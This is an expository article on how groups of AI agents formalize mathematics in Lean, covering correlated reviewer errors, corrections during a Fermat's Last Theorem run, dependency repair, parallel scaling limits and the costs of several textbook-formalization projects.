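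*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between errors across pairs of models was 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one without the answer key. Lean can identify a valid formal proof, but it can't identify the right answer to a legal question.

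Repeated checking helps less when the checks share blind spots. If each check has an independent 10% chance of missing any given error, two checks leave 1% of errors and three leave 0.1%. If the reviewer always misses the same 10%, that 10% remains after any number of checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) covers the cases in between by giving each error its own chance of getting past the reviewer. The errors that are almost certain to get past the reviewer limit what more checks by the same reviewer can achieve.

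Even reviewers with unrelated blind spots may help less than expected. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports a simulation in which an answer had to satisfy four such reviewers. The blind-spot rate, roughly the share of errors they missed, fell from 76% to 40%. It would have fallen to about 24% if the reviewers had made mistakes only in their blind spots, but they occasionally made others. The simulation assumes that blind spots exist, so it can't show how large they are in real models.

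None of these studies measured errors in mathematical proofs, but the concern also applies to proofs if the same model writes and reviews them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted research in economic theory, acknowledges that its procedure would not detect a flawed lemma that both the proposing and the verifying model accept.

### False lemmas in the Fermat run

The August 2026 Fermat run shows both the risk of using copies of one model and some ways to reduce it. On the last evening, an agent approved a false lemma after cancelling a multiplication where this isn't allowed, and withdrew its approval after another agent objected. About two and a half hours earlier, an agent made the same kind of mistake in a calculation but noticed it without help. Anthropic doesn't identify the agents, so one agent may have made both mistakes, but copies of a model can be expected to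 repeat errors like this.

The agent that objected was also a copy of Claude. The same model can evidently make a mistake in one run and recognise it in another, perhaps because it has a different task or starts from a different example. The objection relied on a counterexample in which two functions differ by a fixed shift that the multiplication removes. The lemma is true for functions that preserve the group structure, but its wording didn't require this.

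That morning, an agent had refuted another approved lemma by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. Nobody had started on a proof, so the mistake wasted little more than the work on the two reviews.

Calculations also corrected two mistakes earlier in the run:

- On the third day, an agent planned a proof on the assumption that the coefficients of certain series have bounded denominators. Another agent pointed out a counterexample. A simplified version is 1/(1 + q/p) = 1 − q/p + q²/p² − …, where the denominators p, p², and so on grow without limit. The agent dropped its plan but noted that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true.
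- On the eighth day, an agent recalled that a certain algebraic structure has only one class. By a known formula, adding a fraction of the form 1/w for each class, where w is a whole number, should give 5/12. A single class can't give 5/12, so the agent went back and concluded that there are two.

In each case, the group found the mistake through a specific example or number that didn't fit. An agent can repeat a plausible argument with the same gap, but a calculation often fails in a different way from the argument, even when the same model does both. Calculations can also miss errors, because a false lemma may hold in every case tested. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a numerical check that uses only one set of random numbers.

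These cases aren't enough to estimate d, the share of errors that a checker catches. Anthropic does not report how many statements the agents reviewed, how many were false, or how many false ones passed. Claude also chose most of the published excerpts, so they may include a larger share of interesting corrections than the run as a whole.

### What has to be redone

After finding an error, the group has to work out how much of its other work depends on it. This varies with what was wrong:

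| What was wrong | What needs new work | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of a true statement | That proof | Everything that uses the statement |
| A statement | The statement and every proof that uses it | The claims it depended on, and unrelated branches |
| A definition | Every statement that relies on it, and their proofs | Results that don't rely on the definition |

For example, suppose the prime-factor claim in Euclid's proof omitted the words "from 2 upward", so that it also covered the number 1. Adding the condition makes the claim true, but the proof of the theorem must now show that N! + 1 is at least 2 before using the claim. That step is easy, and the theorem itself doesn't change. The size claim doesn't use the prime-factor claim, so its proof can stay as it is.

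A correction spreads upward only until it reaches claims whose statements can stay the same. If the new condition had not held for N! + 1, the group would have had to find another proof or change the theorem, and changing the theorem could have forced changes in anything that used it. Repairing a branch can still be quick. On the ninth day of the Fermat run, it took agents less than three hours.

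How far an error spreads also depends on the shape of the dependency graph. If every claim rests on two subclaims of its own and the argument is 20 levels deep, there are about two million claims, but an error in one at the bottom can affect only the 20 that depend on it. If many branches share a lemma or a definition, an error in it can affect most of the graph. These shared claims are therefore good candidates for extra review.

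In the model by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, authors mark only the path they have checked. A recorded dependency graph removes this weakness because a program can follow every arrow from the false claim and mark all the affected claims at once, including C in the example above. In an argument written in ordinary language, someone first has to find the dependencies, and authors don't always mention every fact they rely on.

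### What machine checking leaves open

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ would be the wrong way to estimate the reliability of the Fermat proof. Agents certainly made errors in far more than one in 1,000 attempts, but Lean rejected the faulty proofs. If the kernel works correctly and the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove a false lemma such as `gotsman_linial`, so it can delay a proof but can't become part of a finished one.

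The meaning of a statement or a definition can still be wrong. For a single theorem, only its own statement and the definitions it depends on matter, so Chen and colleagues can leave most lemmas on Prove2Me unreviewed.

The Fermat proof contains many definitions and theorems that are narrower than their names suggest. Its versions of Ribet's theorem, Mazur's theorem, and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem cover only the cases this proof needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as formalizations of the general theorems. These limits don't weaken the final result, because its statement doesn't use the narrower definitions and the project also derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from it. But someone who mistook the project's version of Ribet's theorem for the general one could draw a false conclusion about a case it doesn't cover.

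The number of statements people have to trust therefore depends on what they want to use. Suppose a reviewer approves an unfaithful statement 1% of the time. A single theorem whose definitions are all in Mathlib then has a 99% chance of being stated correctly, however many lemmas its proof contains. For a textbook with 340 target statements, like the one Gloeckle and colleagues formalized, the chance that all of them are stated correctly is about 3%, even if every proof is correct.

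## Speed, cost and the limits of adding agents

Because Lean rejects faulty proofs, a group can add agents without making the finished proof less reliable. The time the extra agents save depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

Suppose a project would take one agent W hours in total, and its longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other takes D hours. With P equally fast agents and ideal scheduling, the time needed lies between two limits:

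```
larger of W/P and D  ≤  hours needed  ≤  W/P + D
```

The lower limit holds because P agents can do at most P hours of work in an hour, and extra agents can't shorten the chain. The upper limit holds for any schedule in which no agent sits idle while a task is ready. All the agents can be busy at once for at most W/P hours, because by then they would have finished the work. Whenever an agent is idle, others are already working on every ready task, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, which can happen for at most D hours.

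Suppose each of the four claims and the theorem in Euclid's proof takes an hour to prove, and each proof has to wait for the claims it uses. Then W is 5 and D is 3. Two agents can finish in three hours if they start with the factorials and neighbours claims, and a third agent would not make this faster. If the two start with the prime-factor and factorials claims instead, the size claim has to wait for the neighbours claim, and the proof takes four hours.

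For a project with 30,000 hours of work and a 20-hour chain, the limits are:

| Agents | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600 hours | 620 hours |
| 1,000 | 30 hours | 50 hours |
| 10,000 | 20 hours | 23 hours |

Going from 50 agents to 1,000 cuts the time by more than 90%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves at most 30 more hours, and each of the 10,000 agents would be idle at least 85% of the time. Idle agents generate no text, so the language model bill depends mainly on W, but the group may still have to pay for 10,000 machines.

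### Making the chain shorter

The longest path through a dependency graph can be much longer than D, because an agent can prove a claim before anyone has proved the claims it depends on. If all five statements in Euclid's proof are ready at the start, five agents can prove them in one hour. The only steps that must happen in order are then writing the statements and completing the longest proof. If a statement turns out to be false, this sequence gets longer, because someone has to correct the statement before others can finish the proofs that use it.

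Splitting a long proof can also reduce the time it takes to finish. Suppose the 20-hour chain is one hard lemma, and an agent spends an hour writing a proof sketch that reduces it to four lemmas of five hours each. If four agents then prove these in parallel, the whole proof takes six hours, although the total work rises from 20 hours to 21.

A small group should split its work less finely than a large one. If splitting tasks throughout the project halves D to 10 hours but adds 10% to W, the upper limit falls from 23 hours to about 13 with 10,000 agents, but rises from 620 hours to 670 with 50 agents.

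### Work that grows with the group

The formula leaves out the work of coordinating agents. Suppose each agent reads one message from every other agent, and each message takes a minute to read. This adds less than an hour with 50 agents and about 17 hours with 1,000. With 10,000, it adds 167 hours, so the project would take up to 190 hours and finish later than with 1,000 agents. A shared database or dependency graph avoids most of this reading because agents can look up only what they need.

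A merge queue can create another chain of sequential steps. In Meta's week-long textbook project, about 3,500 runs added a change to the main branch. If each change took three minutes to check and the queue handled one at a time, checking 3,500 changes would take more than a week, however many agents there were. Checking changes in batches, as Mathlib does, shortens this chain.

Shared hardware can have the same effect. Gloeckle and colleagues spread the textbook project over eight machines with a shared network drive. The drive was sometimes so busy that copying or compiling the project timed out, especially when many agents restarted together. The team had to add delays to stagger the agents' starts.

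### What the projects cost

Chen and colleagues list the cost of four projects that people and their agents completed on Prove2Me in the summer of 2026, next to Meta's textbook project:

| Project | Agents | Days | Lines of Lean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's algebraic combinatorics textbook | 30,000 runs | 7 | 130,000 | $100,000 |
| Exact matrix completion | 9 | 16 | 81,000 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 3 | 8 | 55,000 | $400 |
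| *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | 6 | 13 | 151,000 | $400 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, a textbook | 4 | 7 | 17,000 | $200 |

Meta's project cost about 77 cents per line and the one on *Bandit Algorithms* about a quarter of a cent, but these figures measure different things, so they don't show that Prove2Me is 300 times as efficient. The figure for Meta is an estimate of what its agents' use of the model would cost at the provider's prices. For the other projects, Chen and colleagues counted $200 a month for each person's AI subscription. This flat fee doesn't show how much computation the agents used or what it cost the provider.

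The numbers of agents aren't comparable either. Meta's 30,000 runs include many short ones, such as reviews of a single change, while the Prove2Me figures are counts of the agents involved in a whole project.

Chen and colleagues describe these as case studies rather than a controlled experiment. The projects differ in their sources, the difficulty of those sources, the ways of working and the generations of models. Newer models or a better platform could explain the low costs, and separating the two would require running the same model with and without the platform. The list also includes only completed projects, so it doesn't show how often such projects fail.

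### Why long conversations are expensive

Meta's $100,000 works out to about $200 per page of the textbook, or $300 per target. Gloeckle and colleagues think this matches or undercuts the cost of a team of human experts, though the human cost is their own estimate. Only about $14,000 paid for text the model wrote, and the rest paid for text it read, mostly its own earlier conversation.

Each time an agent takes a turn, the model processes the whole conversation so far. In a run of 55 turns, roughly the average in this project, it processes the first message 55 times. If each turn adds m tokens, the total for T turns is:

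```
m × T × (T + 1) / 2
```

Providers can store text the model has already processed and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Without this discount, the project would have cost about $430,000 instead of $100,000. The lower figure is uncertain because the logs didn't record how often the discount applied, so Gloeckle and colleagues estimated that frequency by treating all the conversations as equally long.

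According to the formula, using more agents can save money even when speed doesn't matter. Two agents that take 55 turns each process about half as much text in total as one agent that takes 110. With the discount, this cuts the cost of reading by about a third. LEVER, which gave agents one subclaim at a time, saved money mainly this way. The saving shrinks if each agent also has to read the other's work.

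About half of the input tokens used on the textbook went to runs that ended when the team restarted the system or something failed, and only a fifth went to runs whose changes entered the main branch. Gloeckle and colleagues expect that fixing such problems could make a similar project three to ten times cheaper without a better model.

### Twenty-six textbooks

An overlapping team at Meta tried to correct several of these problems in a larger project. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoformBot, which the team used to formalize parts of 26 freely available textbooks and sets of lecture notes, mainly with Claude Opus 4.6. Each book took about a week. An orchestrator turns the book into a graph of tasks, and a program starts a task only when the tasks it depends on are complete. A separate agent studies failed attempts and writes advice that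 the next worker must read. A supervisor program checks the affected targets after each merge, and other agents create tasks to repair whatever is still wrong.

The agents completed 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71%, in about 484,000 lines of Lean. The team stopped work on each book before it was complete, when further results became too expensive. A target counts as complete even if its proof uses another target that still has a gap, so the share of targets with no gaps beneath them may be lower than 71%. Three AI judges also had to approve each target, one each for faithfulness, proof integrity and code quality.

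Rammal and colleagues report their total in tokens weighted by typical prices, not in dollars. An output token counts as five ordinary input tokens, and a stored input token counts as a tenth of one. About 76% of the weighted tokens went to the workers. Most of the rest went to reviewing, planning and evaluation, which the simple formula leaves out.

They also tested which parts of the system were useful. The test used a short set of notes on algebraic combinatorics with 39 targets, and each version had the same budget of 600 million weighted tokens:

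| Version | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77% |
| No orchestrator to revise the plan | 64% |
| No agent to study failed attempts | 57% |
| No supervisor to check targets after merges | 51% |

The version without the orchestrator did better than the full system up to about 100 million tokens. Revising the plan was apparently worthwhile only after the easier targets were finished. The test covered only one short set of notes, and a difference of 13 percentage points is about five targets, so the ranking of the versions might change with another book.

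The choice of model made a larger difference. With one worker per task and 1.2 billion weighted tokens, the full system completed 92% of the targets when it ran Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% when it ran Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In another test, several workers raced on the same task, and the system cancelled the others once one had passed every check. After four hours, one worker per task had completed 44% of the targets. Groups of three and five had completed between 62% and 68%, and five workers brought little benefit over three. Both group sizes were also ahead of single workers at low token budgets, even though they used tokens on discarded attempts. Rammal and colleagues suggest that racing gets the early, easy tasks done with less wasted exploration, which lets agents start on later tasks sooner.

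### Why lines of code are a poor measure

The results for individual books show how little the number of lines reveals about progress:

| Book or notes | Targets completed | Lines of Lean | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real analysis | 175 of 177 | 2,224 | 0.6 billion |
| Differential geometry | 112 of 147 | 8,942 | 1.9 billion |
| High-dimensional statistics | 65 of 73 | 31,715 | 1.0 billion |
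| Representations of Lie groups | 74 of 185 | 50,594 | 45.4 billion |

The agents wrote 23 times as many lines for Lie groups as for real analysis but completed fewer than half as many targets, probably because Mathlib already covers much of basic real analysis, so a few lines can often finish a proof. When the library lacks the underlying theory, agents have to build it first. Line count is also a poor measure of effort, since the statistics notes took about half as many tokens as the geometry notes but produced more than three times as many lines.

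More lines can even be a sign of poor coordination. In Meta's earlier project, agents defined the same kind of partition in three different chapters. When someone noticed, an agent put a shared definition in a separate file, which temporarily raised the number of copies to four. Two chapters switched to the shared definition. The third had about 8,000 lines built on its own version, so the agents kept that version and proved it equivalent to the shared one. If progress is measured in lines, all of this counts as progress, and removing the duplicates would count as a loss. The August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with its many copied lines, would also rank far above the shorter November proof.

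Completed targets are a better measure because a program lists them from the source before the agents start work. But they vary greatly in difficulty. A completed target took about 3 million weighted tokens in real analysis and 613 million in Lie groups. The Lie group notes used a quarter of the whole project's tokens for less than 3% of its completed targets. Someone who uses the project's average to estimate how many tokens another book will need could be wrong by a large factor.

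### When a group does worse than one agent

These projects were too large for one agent to finish in a reasonable time, but a single agent can be the better choice for smaller tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of agent group on six sets of tasks, none of which were proofs. It tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All had the same tools and prompts and a matched computation budget, so a group couldn't do better just by using more computation.

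The table gives the single agent's average success rate and how much the groups' average rates differed from it, in relative terms:

| Task | Single agent | Worst kind of group | Best kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
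| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The financial questions divided well. One agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and a lead agent could combine their results. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, means looking up a recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it, in that order. In one example, a group gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the third could have done everything alone. Nearly all the work was in the formula's chain, so extra agents had little to do except exchange messages.

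Kim and colleagues also compared how errors spread in each kind of group:

| Structure | Average success | Average turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate each other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Lead agent with helpers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Lead agent, with some messages between helpers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

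The last column estimates, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. According to Kim and colleagues, failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply a factor of about 1.2 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other groups. In their statistical analysis, error amplification also had no clear effect on success after they accounted for other differences.

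The result for independent agents is weak evidence about groups that use Lean. In this study, a program combined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so a wrong answer could spoil a right one. With Lean, a group can discard every failed proof and keep one that works.

Kim and colleagues suggest that groups of agents stop being useful when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is a rough guide at best. A single agent succeeded on 63% of the office tasks, but agents that debated each other still did slightly better. The threshold comes from a statistical model that explained about 37% of the variation in new data, and six sets of tasks are a small basis for a general rule.

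The budget also limits what the study shows about long proofs. Each attempt had about 4,800 tokens for reasoning on average, or 1,200 for each of four agents before they send any messages. A typical run in Meta's first textbook project produced nearly 19,000 tokens, and each of the project's thousands of runs had its own budget. In separate tests with up to nine agents, the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less from additional agents. These tests can't show how a thousand agents would do on a proof that divides into thousands of lemmas.

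The evidence on whether elaborate groups of agents are better for proofs is mixed. Goedel-Architect's blueprint method clearly outperformed a single agent with tools on competition problems. But in tests of AlphaProof Nexus, a system for proving theorems in Lean, the simplest agent also proved all nine of the Erdős problems that the system had solved, though it cost more than the elaborate version on the hardest ones.
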